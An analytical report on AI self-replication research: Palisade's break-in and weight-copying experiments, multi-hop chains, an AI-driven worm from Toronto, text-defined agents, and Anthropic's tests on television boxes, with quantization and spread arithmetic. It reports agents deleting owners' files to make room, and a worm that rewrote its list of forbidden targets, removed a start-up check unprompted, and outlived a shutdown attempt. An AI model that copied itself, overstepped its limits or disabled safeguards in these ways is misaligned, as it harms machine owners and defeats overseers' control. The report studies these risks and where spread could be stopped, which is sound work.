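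| Model | GPUs used | Likely precision | Weights at that precision | Weights at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Two H100s | 8 bits | 119 GB | 75 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | One A100 | Probably 8 bits | 35 GB | 17.5 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | One A100 | 8 or 16 bits | 27 or 54 GB | 13.5 GB |

The last column comes from the size formula, except for the 122B figure. That figure is higher than the formula predicts because whoever quantized the model left its most sensitive parts at 16 bits.

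One of Air and colleagues' main conclusions is that the two newer small models put self-copying within reach of consumer hardware, because both fall below the 40-billion-parameter limit that Epoch AI gives for a card like the RTX 5090. That card has 32 GB of memory. It can't hold the 27B model at 16 bits, and at 8 bits only about 5 GB would remain for everything else. The conclusion therefore depends on a 4-bit version working about as well as the one Palisade tested. This is plausible, since Jang and colleagues found no significant loss in Qwen-3.6-27B's performance as a customer-service agent at 4 bits, but customer service doesn't involve installing inference software on an unfamiliar server, as self-copying does.

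Quantization would also let a desktop computer host the 122B model. The 4-bit version runs on Nvidia's DGX Spark, which has 128 GB of memory, instead of on two data-centre GPUs.

### Strong agents that installed a weaker model

Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 installed Qwen's weights rather than their own, a distinction that news coverage often blurs. The headline of The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* (2026) suggests that the agents behind the 81% figure copied themselves, though the article explains that they copied Qwen instead.

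The payload stayed the same, but the acting models' skill improved quickly. Opus 4, from May 2025, succeeded in 2 of 36 runs, Opus 4.5 in 6 of 37, and Opus 4.6, from February 2026, in 29 of 36. GPT-5 failed in all 47 of its runs and GPT-5.1 in all 85. Anthropic and OpenAI do not publish the sizes of these models, so the improvement can't be separated from any change in size.

In this arrangement, the acting model can be any size, because the target server only has to hold the payload, a smaller model. A frontier model could in principle choose whichever small model suits the machine it has reached, including one distilled from its own outputs. But the new copy would have only the small model's abilities. If Anthropic cut off the Opus agent's access, the agent would stop, but the Qwen copies it had already installed would keep running.

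Air and colleagues saw agents, most often those running Opus 4.6, download the Qwen weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the attacking machine. Downloading could let an agent fetch a smaller version of the model to fit a smaller host, but it works only while Hugging Face offers the model and the target can reach the site. An agent that copies the weights from its current machine doesn't need Hugging Face, so removing a model from public libraries would not stop existing copies from spreading.

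### From one copy to the next

For a population of copies to grow, each new copy must be able to make others. To test this, Air and colleagues saved the exact state of a target after a successful run, started the new copy from that state and gave it another target. They repeated this once more, using the 122B model throughout.

| Hop | Runs without a refusal | Gained full control | Copy answered requests | Success rate |
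|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 47 | 30 | 9 | 19% |
| Second | 114 | 107 | 10 | 9% |
| Third | 94 | 90 | 6 | 6% |

The copies broke into their targets more often than the original had, but they failed more often at copying the weights. In the second hop, they found the model files in 49 runs but got the weights onto the target in only 22. The weights were unchanged, so the model itself should have been as capable as before. The software that the previous agent set up may have been less suitable, and the targets also differed.

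Each of these rates applies only to runs that started from a successful earlier copy. If an agent had only one attempt at each hop, its chance of completing all three would be about 0.19 × 0.09 × 0.06, or 1 in 1,000. A real agent could try again after a failure, but that would take more time and give people more chances to notice.

Qwen3.6-27B completed such a chain outside the containers. Air and colleagues rented four virtual machines, in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, and gave a single instruction to an agent on the first. The agent broke into the second machine, copied its own weights, harness and instruction there, and started the new copy. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the copy there did the same to the fourth. The researchers had prepared each target, given it a suitable 80 GB GPU and arranged for each copy to find the next machine at the same address.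 They stopped the chain after three hops, though the last copy could still have continued.

The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, or about 54 minutes per hop. If the weights were at 16 bits, each hop had to transfer 54 GB, which required an average speed of at least 134 Mbit/s even if the break-in and installation took no time. The same upload would take six hours on a 20 Mbit/s home connection. The chain shows that a model on one GPU can spread across continents when fast connections and prepared hosts are available, but a single completed run doesn't show how often this would work.

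Palisade also released a simulator that projects how quickly copies could multiply. According to The Decoder, it gave 13,000 copies within twelve hours for Opus, on the assumption of unlimited targets, and the researchers called this an upper limit. A simple formula gives the same number. If every copy makes one attempt per round and succeeds with probability *p*, then after *n* rounds

copies = (1 + *p*)ⁿ

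Each experimental hop took 30 to 60 minutes. With 45-minute rounds, twelve hours allow 16 rounds, and at Opus 4.6's success rate of 81% the formula gives about 13,000 copies. But the copies would be of Qwen, so Qwen agents would carry out most attacks from the third round onwards. Over 16 rounds, the 122B model's 19% success rate gives about 16 copies, and the 27B model's 33% gives about 100. The 6% rate measured on the third hop gives fewer than three. The projection therefore depends mostly on the capability of the models that fit on the target servers.

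### Earlier tests with access provided

Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University had already tested the copying without the break-in. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024), they told agents to copy themselves on a server with eight A100s. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded in nine of ten trials and Llama-3.1-70B in five. The copy ran on the same server as the original, so the agents did not have to find another host or send it the weights. A forum post, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line*, called the study "a rather crude attempt" and pointed to the small number of trials.

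For an initial test in that study, Pan and colleagues connected two machines with mid-range GPUs over a local network and used 4-bit versions of the two models. The 72B model's weights take up about 36 GB at 4 bits, down from 145 GB at 16 bits. The researchers report that the agent put a working, independent copy on the second machine, but they give no success rate. The test is direct evidence that a 4-bit model can copy itself between computers, and it came 17 months before the Palisade experiment.

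Pan and colleagues' larger 2025 study covered 32 models, with ten trials each. The agent received login details for a target container, and 11 models copied themselves there at least once. The smallest successful models had about 14 billion parameters. Qwen2.5-14B succeeded in 30% of its trials. Pan and colleagues also give a lower figure of 10% for a 14B model, which may refer to Microsoft's similarly sized Phi-4. At 4 bits, a model of this size needs only about 7.4 GB.

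The 2025 results also give indirect evidence that one of the successful models was quantized. The 123B Mistral model, which succeeded in 70% of its trials, needs 246 GB at 16 bits, but the target had a single GPU with 80 GB. To fit, the model would have had to use about 5 bits per weight or fewer, and a file name in one log refers to the quantization method GPTQ, so it was probably running at 4 bits. Qwen2.5-32B had the same success rate with about a quarter of the parameters. General ability predicted success better than size alone. No model with an average score below 39 on LiveBench, a broad set of tests, copied itself.

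Pan and colleagues also tested a target machine with too little disk space for the model. The agent, running on Qwen2.5-72B, made room by deleting existing files. This worked, but on a real machine the owner might well notice the missing files. A smaller model would need to delete files less often.

In February 2026, researchers at the Shanghai AI Laboratory published another kind of test in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*. They put agents in charge of a service on a computing cluster, where an automated process kept shutting down the service's instances. The agents were told to keep the service available, and their instructions did not mention copying. An agent succeeded if it moved the service to a new, separate deployment, which the automated process did not shut down.

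Of 21 model variants, 14 never escaped the deployment that was being shut down. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, succeeding in 70% of its runs, and the smallest model to succeed was Qwen3-32B, at 10%. Many of the others kept adding instances to the same deployment. Qwen3-8B and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 both launched new instances in 60% of their runs but never escaped. As in Zhang and colleagues' earlier experiment, the cluster's management software did the copying, so a model 50 times as large was no harder to launch. The test measured whether agents understood what threatened the service, not whether they could move their weights to another machine.

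### Were the targets too easy?

Security experts outside Palisade mostly accepted the result but doubted that it would carry over to real networks. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, told the Guardian that the test environments were "like soft jelly in many cases" (Landymore, *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, Futurism). He expected a much less frightening outcome in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), Jeff Watkins, chief AI officer at a consultancy, similarly described the agents' work as a sequence of fairly standard intrusion steps.

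Air and colleagues concede much of this. Each target had one easily exploited flaw and none of the firewalls, limits on repeated requests or intrusion detection that a company might use. The applications also stored login details for the whole server, which real web applications rarely expose, so a real attacker would usually need further steps to gain control of the server. The instructions named the target, whereas an agent outside the laboratory would first have to find one with suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues say their main contribution is the copying that follows a break-in, and that AI models' hacking skills are improving separately.

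This defence is reasonable, and the results let readers judge the break-in and the copying separately. Once the models had full control of the target, Qwen3.6-27B produced a working copy in 16 of 28 runs (57%) and Opus 4.6 did so in 29 of 35 (83%). Websites that are harder to break into would reduce the number of break-ins but would not directly affect these rates. The rates still depend on the host having the right GPU, enough disk space, unrestricted administrator rights and nobody watching.

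O'Reilly also objected to the size of the transfer, comparing sending 100 GB through a company's network after every break-in to walking through a china shop swinging a ball and chain. This applies well to the 119 GB model but less so to the 27B model, whose weights take up at most 54 GB, and 13.5 GB at 4 bits. Watkins considered it infeasible for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because of the resources it would need. Quantization doesn't change that for a model with trillions of parameters.

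Air and colleagues answer the point about monitoring by comparing speeds. A copy takes 30 to 60 minutes, while companies take a median of ten days to detect an intrusion, according to figures they cite from the security company Mandiant. But that median covers all kinds of intrusions, few of which involve moving tens of gigabytes and then running a GPU at full load. The Palisade experiment could not measure how quickly a company would notice an intruder that did both.

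## Worms and agents whose copies do not each carry a model

In Palisade's chain, every new copy needed its own GPU and a full set of weights. An agent needs much less to spread if its copies share a model. Most infected machines then hold only the agent's software and send requests to a model running elsewhere, so even a printer can host a copy. But whoever controls the machine or service running the model can cut off the copies that depend on it.

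### A worm that shares its model

In the most detailed experiment of this kind, a team led by the University of Toronto built a prototype worm, a program that spreads between computers without human help (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, June 2026). Older worms carried a fixed set of attacks. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 machines in 2017 through one major flaw, according to The Star's *Scientists find way to supercharge dangerous computer ‘worms’ with AI* (2026), and patching that flaw protected a machine. The Toronto worm uses a language model to look for weaknesses in each machine it reaches and work out a suitable attack.

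Under the worm's design, an infected machine with a suitable GPU runs the model for itself and other infected machines. Machines without one receive only the agent's software and forward their requests to a GPU host. If that host fails or is overloaded, the requests go to another one.

Guan and colleagues released the worm into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each. Each run started from one infected machine, and the worm received no further help. On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 machines and started a copy of the agent on 20.4, or 62% of the network. Copies made further copies for an average of 5.1 generations and a maximum of seven.

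These runs did not test whether infected machines could run the model. Five of the 33 machines counted as GPU hosts, but in the main runs they had no GPUs, and all 15 runs shared a pool of 30 GPUs outside the test network. Guan and colleagues tested this step separately, using real GPUs and giving the agent full access to the target in advance. The agent got the model running on the new host and started a copy that used it in 22 of 32 attempts (69%). Copying only the agent's software worked in 30 of 32 (94%). As in the Palisade experiments, installing a model was a common point of failure, although here the researchers had given the agent special tools for it.

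### How much sharing saves

The average memory that the model takes up per infected machine is

memory per machine = memory per model × models running ÷ infected machines

The 15 runs had 30 GPUs, an average of two per run, and each GPU held one copy of the model. If the model needs 80 GB, the memory of the smaller GPUs in the pool, then two copies spread over 20.4 infected machines take 80 × 2 ÷ 20.4 = 7.8 GB per machine. Giving every machine its own model would take ten times as much memory, while quantization from 16 to 4 bits saves at most a factor of four. The memory use is also uneven, since most machines hold no part of the model.

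Sharing a model saves memory but not computation. Each target required hundreds of calls to the model, and a GPU in the pool could handle only about three to six requests at once. The worm took about five days to reach half the network, whereas Palisade's chain needed less than an hour for each new machine, though its targets were much easier to break into. Guan and colleagues also found that the number of infected machines grew roughly linearly at first, rather than exponentially as it would if every copy attacked at a constant rate. The fixed pool of GPUs may be one reason, because new copies added requests but no capacity to answer them.

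Machines without GPUs can still keep a worm going by leading it to machines that have them. Suppose that each infected GPU host infects *a* further GPU hosts and *b* ordinary machines on average, and that each ordinary machine infects *c* GPU hosts and *d* ordinary machines. As long as the GPU hosts can keep up with the requests, the early infection grows if

*R* = ½ × [*a* + *d* + √((*a* − *d*)² + 4*bc*)]

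is above 1. With invented values of *a* = 0.5, *b* = 3, *c* = 0.2 and *d* = 0.4, neither kind of machine could sustain the worm alone, because *a* and *d* are both below 1. Together they give *R* = 1.23, and the worm spreads. Halving *b* and *c*, for instance by dividing the network into separate parts, lowers *R* to 0.84, and the worm dies out. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, works through a similar example with two classes of AI agents. There, *R* is 1.092 without countermeasures and 0.381 with isolation and limits on what can persist.

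### The model behind the worm

Guan and colleagues did not name the model, to avoid helping anyone build a similar worm. They disclose that it is an open-weight model from 2025, that they did not fine-tune it, and that quantization let it fit on a single 80 GB GPU. Without quantization, each GPU host would presumably have needed at least two such GPUs, and fewer machines would have qualified. Compression therefore mattered to this worm, but only for the machines that run the model.

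Guan and colleagues estimated that 15 to 20 million GPUs worldwide could run it, most of them with at least 80 GB, by dividing Nvidia's data-centre revenue over four years, about $472 billion, by the price of a GPU. The prices they cite, $25,000 to $40,000, give 12 to 19 million, and this is too high because the revenue also includes networking equipment. There are fewer separate hosts than GPUs, because one server often holds eight. Many of these servers are in data centres whose operators watch them closely, but a worm inside a company needs only one or two hosts.

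The harness made up for some of what a model of this size does not know by looking up public descriptions of vulnerabilities and giving the model the relevant parts when it needed them. On three machines with flaws that became public only after the model's training, 41 of 67 attempts gained full control. A small model's limited memory for facts is therefore a weak safeguard if its harness can supply them. Reliability was a bigger problem, as only 44% of all attempts to take control of a machine succeeded. Most failures came from faulty attack code rather than a wrong choice of method. On one machine, only one of 54 attempts succeeded.

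Guan and colleagues also withheld parts of the harness and its tools, and they plan to share the code only with researchers the university has vetted. They informed several Canadian government bodies before publication. The omissions are sensible for such work, but they make it hard for outsiders to judge how much of the result depends on the model and how much on the surrounding software.

### Containment and the lack of a stealth test

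The agent had full control of the machines it infected and could disable any safeguard on them, so Guan and colleagues put the important containment controls outside the virtual machines. A filter blocked all network traffic that they had not explicitly allowed, and a store of saved files stood in for the internet. The physical servers could not open outside connections either. Another check was meant to prevent anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the laboratory.

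The agent interfered with the safeguards it could reach. In several cases it rewrote a list of machines it was not supposed to attack. When a fault in the start-up check stopped new copies from running, the agent removed the check from their code. Nobody had instructed it to do either. The outer controls held. In another run, which the results exclude, the researchers accidentally packed the network's administrator passwords with the worm. The worm spread much faster, and when the researchers tried to stop it after 80 hours, they missed one agent process, which still had the passwords and started a second wave.

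None of this shows that the worm could spread unnoticed. Guan and colleagues did not tell it to hide or give it tools to do so, and the test network had no antivirus software or active defences. Every machine had at least one weakness and could reach every other machine, which real companies try to avoid. The worm left regular traces that monitoring software could look for. Dan Lahav, chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, told the New York Times (in the article republished by The Star) that AI systems "do weird stuff, and that can trigger security defences". The worm's high failure rate supports that view.

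Guan and colleagues reply that the traces exist because they chose not to build in concealment, and that someone else could use the same model to plan evasion. This is plausible but untested. A hidden worm would also have to disguise the load on its GPU hosts, which are busier than they would be if each served only itself, because they answer requests for many machines.

### Agents made of text

The infected machines in the Toronto design depend on a stolen GPU. An agent that uses a commercial model over the internet doesn't need one. The early replication tests by Kinniment and colleagues included such agents. These agents became common in early 2026 with OpenClaw, a free program that lets people run personal agents on their own computers, usually with a model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI.

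OpenClaw agents differ from one another in a few text files that describe each agent's character and aims. The blogger eggsyntax estimates in *Personality Self-Replicators* that these files total about 50 KB. To copy itself, such an agent has to upload them to another computer, install OpenClaw from its public source and connect it to a model. At 20 Mbit/s, the upload takes about 0.02 seconds. A 27-billion-parameter model quantized to 4 bits is 270,000 times as large and takes an hour and a half to upload at the same speed.

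By this account, such agents could spread sooner than models that copy their own weights, because installing ordinary software takes much less skill than stealing a frontier model and running it elsewhere. eggsyntax expects harms such as scams and spam, similar to those from computer viruses, and considers an existential threat unlikely. The agents would also vary, since each can edit the files that define it, and the versions best at spreading would become more common.

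Some people are interested in helping agents copy themselves. Edwards (2026) describes MoltBunker in *The rise of Moltbook suggests viral AI prompts may be the next big security threat*. The project promised agents a network of computers where they could clone themselves by copying their instruction files. Its advertisement does not show that it worked, and eggsyntax suspects it was a cryptocurrency scam.

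A model provider can cut these agents off. They stop working when Anthropic or OpenAI cancels the access keys they use, however many computers hold their files. Edwards thinks this would partially collapse the OpenClaw network but also annoy some of the companies' keenest customers. A provider would annoy fewer of them if it could single out the harmful agents. It sees the requests that agents send, so it has more evidence than an internet provider has when a machine transfers a model file. But many legitimate programs also send requests day and night without a person watching, so a harmful agent that stays inconspicuous and pays its bills could be hard to recognise.

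An agent can also change providers. As long as only a few companies offer models good enough for long tasks, they can coordinate to block an agent. Blocking becomes harder as open-weight models improve, because many companies rent out the same model and its developer can't withdraw it. In February 2026, Edwards expected that within a year or two hobbyists might run agents as capable as Claude Opus 4.5 on their own hardware, where no provider could stop them. Three months later, Palisade reported that Qwen3.6-27B could break into prepared servers and copy itself, so small open models were already useful for at least some of this work.

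An agent that switches to a local model escapes the provider's control but again needs hardware that can run the model, so quantization matters as much as it did for Palisade's agents. A worm could also combine the two approaches. Guan and colleagues did not let their worm use access keys found on infected machines, but they note that a future version could do so to reduce its dependence on local GPUs.

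Sometimes a worm can spread without copying even the agent's own files. Guan and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a self-replicating message spread between AI email assistants. The assistants read the message and forwarded it, using models that their owners already paid for. The model's size did not limit the spread, but the message could reach only people with a vulnerable assistant.

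### Models that train their offspring

A model can also reproduce without copying its weights, by writing the training program and data for a new model. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) tested this in November 2026 with models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than those people use as agents.

The simplest version starts from a text of 1,791 bytes, which Hintze calls a genome. A model writes out this text when the test environment gives it a fixed prompt. The environment runs the text as a program, which builds a new model with random weights and trains it until it has memorised the same text. The environment then prompts the new model, and the cycle repeats. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the first genome, which trained a model with 1.2 million parameters.

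Hintze followed one line of descent for three generations and drew 20 texts from each model. Each time, 14 or 15 of them were exact copies. The rest had errors, and every error broke the program. In a later experiment, Hintze started with a model that made an exact copy 5.5% of the time and gave a population of 100 a fixed amount of computation per generation. After 16 generations, the rate had risen to 92%, because models that copied themselves more accurately left more working descendants.

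Writing a genome took a much larger model than running one. Hintze asked 34 models to write a genome, and seven succeeded, five of them leading models and the other two the open-weight models Qwen3.6 27B and Gemma 4 31B. None of the 18 models that Hintze ran locally at 4 bits succeeded, and Hintze concludes that models small enough to run locally can't yet write the means of their own replication. That conclusion is too strong, because 4-bit versions of both successful open-weight models fit on a good gaming card. Hintze used those two models through an online service, so the test does not show whether quantization would have made them fail.

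A useful agent also needs to pass on its knowledge. To test whether a model could do this, Hintze used Qwen3-0.6B-Base, an existing model with 0.6 billion parameters. It was too small to invent a suitable genome, so Hintze first trained it to write one out. The genome made the parent generate text and trained a child, starting from random weights, to match the parent's probabilities for each next token. This is distillation, except that the student is as large as the teacher.

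The child learned to reproduce the genome almost perfectly, but after training on about 2 billion tokens it had recovered only about a third of the parent's margin over chance on seven benchmarks. Generating the text and training the child took about two days on an H200, a data-centre GPU, or three on an RTX 5090. Hintze could not tell whether more training would close the gap, because a curve that levelled off at 41% of the parent's margin and a line that kept rising fitted the results equally well.

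Copying the file would have been far easier. At 16 bits, 0.6 billion parameters take up 1.2 GB, which a 20 Mbit/s connection can upload in eight minutes, and the copy is exact. The difference grows with size. The computation for training is roughly

computation = 6 × parameters × training tokens

A 27B model has 45 times as many parameters. If it also needed 45 times as many tokens, training it would take about 2,000 times as much computation, or about 11 years at the speed of Hintze's H200 run. Better hardware would shorten this, but an agent that can read its own weights has little reason to retrain them from scratch. An agent that can't read them would do better to start from a public model and train it further, as DeepSeek did to make R1's student models.

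Very small models avoid these costs, and Hintze warns that one selected to exploit a security weakness is "within reach", but there is little evidence for this. The most capable of these models evolved a table of 64 entries that solved a simple game of catching falling blocks. Attacking a computer requires far more varied behaviour, and a conventional worm can already carry a fixed attack without a language model.

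### Where each could be stopped

| | Toronto worm | Text-defined agent | Retrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a new machine receives | Agent software, plus the model if it has a suitable GPU | About 50 KB of text and a public program | A program that trains a new model |
| What it depends on | At least one infected GPU host | A model service and an account | Enough computing power for training; for a pre-trained model, also a parent that runs throughout |
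| Who could stop it centrally | Nobody outside the infected network | The model provider | Nobody, once training has finished |
| Other ways to stop it | Disconnecting GPU hosts, dividing the network | Closing its server or payment account | Stopping the training run or deleting the new model |

Guan and colleagues write that their worm has no single point of failure because disabling any subset of infected machines leaves the others running. This is true only if the remaining machines include a GPU host. In a network like theirs, disconnecting the five GPU hosts would leave the other 28 machines without a model to answer their requests, unless the worm could reach a GPU elsewhere. The agent's software would remain on those machines and could resume work if it found a new model.

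Compression makes that defence harder. If the worm's model needed 16 GB instead of 80, ordinary gaming computers could run it, and a defender would have many more machines to find. Splitting one model across several weak devices, as Anthropic did with television boxes, could have a similar effect. Compression makes no difference to a printer that only forwards requests. It matters to a text-defined agent only after its provider cuts it off, because the agent then needs a model that fits on hardware it can reach.

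## Anthropic's test of small models on television boxes

The Toronto worm needed at least one infected machine with a data-centre GPU. In October 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a study by Zhou and Freeman of whether a worm could spread without such a GPU. The study looked at internet-of-things devices, which are everyday products with a small computer inside, such as smart ovens and cheap Android television boxes. Zhou and Freeman concluded that small models may be only months away from copying themselves across such devices, and that nobody could shut down the resulting worm from one central point.

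Several experiments with different models led to that conclusion. The table is based on *Anthropic warns self-replicating AI could spread to your smart devices* (2026), by the security company Red Code.

| Experiment | Acting model | Payload model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a model on 15 television boxes | None | Gemma4-26B-A4B | 0.39 tokens a second |
| Setting up nine types of hardware | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.1-8B | Worked on eight |
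| Setting up devices with notes from earlier copies | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama3.1-8B | Success rose from 45% to as much as 84% |
| Spreading through eight emulated devices | GLM-5.2 | Llama3.1-8B | Reached all eight in four of five trials |

In none of these did a model install its own weights on a television box and carry on from there.

### Fifteen boxes, one model

The boxes each cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, for a total of $825 and 60 GB. Each box ran one piece of Gemma. The model produced 0.39 tokens a second, so a command of 100 tokens would have taken more than four minutes.

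The boxes almost certainly ran a quantized version of Gemma, at 8 bits or fewer. At 16 bits, its 25.2 billion parameters would take up 50.4 GB, or 3.4 GB per box, leaving only about 0.6 GB on each for Android, the inference software and the model's cache.

Quantization also determines how many devices each copy occupies. The last column below assumes that 2.5 GB of each box's memory is free for weights.

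| Precision | Weights | Share per box with 15 boxes | Boxes needed with 2.5 GB free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 50.4 GB | 3.4 GB | 21 |
| 8 bits | 25.2 GB | 1.7 GB | 11 |
| 4 bits | 12.6–17.2 GB | 0.8–1.1 GB | 6 or 7 |

A copy split across fewer boxes is more reliable, because the model stops if any of its pieces becomes unavailable. If each box is switched on and connected 95% of the time, independently of the others, all the boxes in a set of 15 are available 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵), compared with 70% for a set of seven. A worm could keep spare copies of each piece, but those would occupy more boxes.

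Anyone who can choose the hardware has better options than television boxes for running this model. Findley (2026), in *Running Gemma 4 26B at 5 tokens/sec on a 13-year-old Xeon*, ran it at 8 bits on an old storage server that cost less than $300 and had no GPU. The server produced about 5.2 tokens a second, 13 times as many as the boxes. Ordinary computers with enough memory could therefore also host the model, even without a GPU. Television boxes are useful to a worm because they are numerous and poorly secured.

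### Getting a model to run on an unfamiliar device

The set-up experiment tested whether a model could start the inference software, the step that stopped many of Palisade's agents. Qwen3.5-9B got Llama3.1-8B running on eight of nine types of hardware. This is the best evidence in the study that a small model can handle unfamiliar devices, whereas a conventional worm can handle only those its author has prepared for.

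The inference software would not start on Findley's server because its fast routines used processor instructions introduced after the server was built. A free AI model nearly fixed this, and Findley then finished the job with Claude. This was one unusual machine, and a person was directing the work, but a self-copying agent would have to fix this kind of fault alone.

Neither model in the set-up experiment would fit comfortably on one of the television boxes. At 4 bits, Llama's weights take up about 4 GB and Qwen's about 4.5 GB, and each box has 4 GB of memory in total. To install itself, a Qwen agent would need a device with more memory or at least two boxes.

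A model that fits on one cheap device may not be good enough to use it. In *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, Saxton (2026) put a 4-bit version of Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters, a 768 MB file, on a home computer with 4 GB of memory. The model was given three rules and a list of three devices it could control. It followed the rules but tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist. This was one informal test of an older model, but an agent that invents a light would probably also invent files and network addresses.

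Zhou and Freeman found that a small model got better results, with no change to its weights, when agents left notes for later copies. Qwen's success rate at setting up inference rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. A note takes up a few kilobytes, so it adds almost nothing to the transfer, but the next copy has to fit it into its context.

This matters for the argument that small models are safe because they know too little. The Toronto worm's harness looked up missing facts, while here the agents got them from one another. However, the 84% is the best result from the later generations, and notes about one device may not help much with another type. A wrong note could also mislead every copy that reads it.

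By contrast, Red Code reports no measurable improvement from giving Qwen access to a stronger model, Anthropic's Opus 4.8, as an adviser. One possible reason is that Qwen mostly lacked details about the particular device, which earlier copies had learned by trying and Opus could only guess. Another is that Qwen made mistakes when following good advice. Either way, the result gives a small agent little reason to depend on a commercial model that its provider could cut off.

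### The model that spread was not a small one

For the spreading experiment, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one. The worm had to find the others, copy itself to them and set up a working model on each. Nolan reports that GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model to complete every step. Smaller models managed individual steps but could not complete the whole sequence.

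GLM-5.2 is far too large for the boxes. The first model in its series, GLM-5, has 744 billion parameters. If GLM-5.2 is the same size, its weights take up about 1.5 TB at 16 bits and 372 GB at 4 bits. Even the 4-bit weights are six times the combined memory of all 15 boxes. With 2.5 GB free on each box, one 4-bit copy would need 149 boxes.

In this study, the model that can complete the process doesn't fit on the hardware, and the one that fits can't complete it. GLM-5.2 installed Llama3.1-8B, much as Opus 4.6 installed Qwen in the Palisade experiments. The Llama copies could not have continued the worm's work at the same level, because Llama3.1-8B is older and much weaker than GLM-5.2 or Opus 4.6.

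Why small models fail at the whole process when they can do most of its parts is partly a matter of arithmetic. Starting from one device, a worm has to set up seven more to reach all eight. If each succeeds with probability *p* and the worm gets one try at each, the chance of reaching them all is

*p*⁷

At Qwen's early success rate of 45%, the chance of reaching all eight devices is about 1 in 270. At 84%, it is 30%. To reach all eight in 80% of trials, as GLM-5.2 did, an agent needs a success rate of about 97% or the ability to notice failures and try again. GLM-5.2 had only five trials, so its true rate of reaching all eight could be anywhere from about 30% to 99%.

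Reaching every device is a stricter test than a real worm would face. A worm that fails on half of its targets can still spread, provided it keeps finding new targets and copies itself at least as fast as people remove the copies.

### Days for each copy

A worm spreads more slowly on slow hardware. In Red Code, Anthropic estimates that preparing devices takes 28 to 51 hours with Qwen3.5-9B and 71 to 150 hours with Gemma4-26B-A4B. Palisade's agents took less than an hour per hop on data-centre GPUs.

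Uploading the file takes very little of that time. At 20 Mbit/s, a household can upload Qwen's 4.5 GB in half an hour and a 4-bit Gemma in less than two hours. The rest goes mostly to running the model to work out what to do. At 0.39 tokens a second, it could generate about 100,000 to 210,000 tokens in 71 to 150 hours, a normal amount for an agent on a long technical task. Further compression would therefore help on these devices mainly by making the model faster, since the processor would have less data to read from memory for each token.

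How fast the population grows depends on the time per attempt, *t*, and the chance of success, *p*. If every copy keeps trying and never runs out of targets, then

doubling time = *t* × ln 2 ÷ ln(1 + *p*)

With Qwen's estimated times, a success rate of 45% gives a doubling time of 2.2 to 4 days, and 84% gives 1.3 to 2.4 days. Leaving notes would therefore cut the doubling time by more than a third. These figures leave out the time needed to find and break into each device. They are consistent with Zhou and Freeman's estimate of a doubling time of days.

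Twenty doublings turn one copy into about a million. At an 84% success rate, Qwen would take four to seven weeks to reach a million copies. Gemma would take seven weeks to three and a half months to reach 133,000, even if every attempt worked and the estimated hours covered a full set of 15 boxes. If those hours cover only one box, Gemma would need six to thirteen weeks to make its first new copy, preparing the boxes one at a time.

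At that speed, people would have time to respond, for instance by having internet providers quarantine infected customers. But a worm nobody noticed in its first month could be very large by the end of its second.

### Will small models catch up by the end of 2026?

Zhou and Freeman tracked how quickly small models, those with 30 billion parameters or fewer, had improved. They forecast that if that rate continues, small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026. They add that small models able to copy their own weights may be possible soon after.

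Other trends give different dates. If GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters, a 30B model has to match it with about a twenty-fifth as many. By the densing law, that would take about 16 months. Even counting from the release of Z.ai's earlier GLM-5 in February 2026, the date would be June 2027. Epoch AI's estimates of how far small and open models trail the best ones suggest a shorter wait of roughly two to eight months after a model like GLM-5.2, which makes the end of 2026 quite possible.

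Neither comparison measures how well small models can set up software on unfamiliar hardware. That skill might improve faster than general ability, because developers now train small models heavily on coding and command-line work. It might also improve more slowly, because it requires many steps to all succeed.

Results from other groups are mixed. Qwen3.6-27B, which is under the 30B limit, completed Palisade's self-copying chain on good hardware before Anthropic published its forecast. The remaining step is for a small model to do this on weak and unfamiliar devices. The security tests by García-Carrasco and colleagues in November give less support to steady progress, since Qwen3.8-27B did no better at full precision than Qwen3.6-27B.

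The newest candidate is Qwen 4. *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) announced it on Hugging Face on December 4 as a model for use "on-device", meaning on people's own hardware. Running Qwen 4 in Anthropic's spreading experiment would be the most direct test of the forecast.

Even a model that passed the test would have shown less than the forecast's wording suggests, because it would only have matched GLM-5.2 at installing a different, weaker model on devices with no password. To sustain a worm on television boxes, it would also have to do this while running on the boxes themselves, at a fraction of a token per second and with any loss of reliability from quantization.

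### What two million boxes could do

For the size of a possible outbreak, Anthropic's researchers looked to Kimwolf, a botnet, or network of hijacked devices under one operator's control. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*, Kimwolf infected more than two million devices, mostly off-brand Android television boxes. If each copy of Gemma needs 15 of them, then

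copies = 2,000,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 133,000

total speed = 133,000 × 0.39 ≈ 52,000 tokens per second

This estimate is generous because it treats every device as a 4 GB box that is always on, and assumes that a set of boxes spread over 15 homes works as well as a set in one laboratory. If each box passes its results to the next and every step between homes takes 30 milliseconds, the delays add 0.45 seconds to each token and lower the speed from 0.39 to 0.33 tokens a second, which is tolerable. Some ways of splitting a model require the devices to exchange data many times per token, and those would slow down much more.

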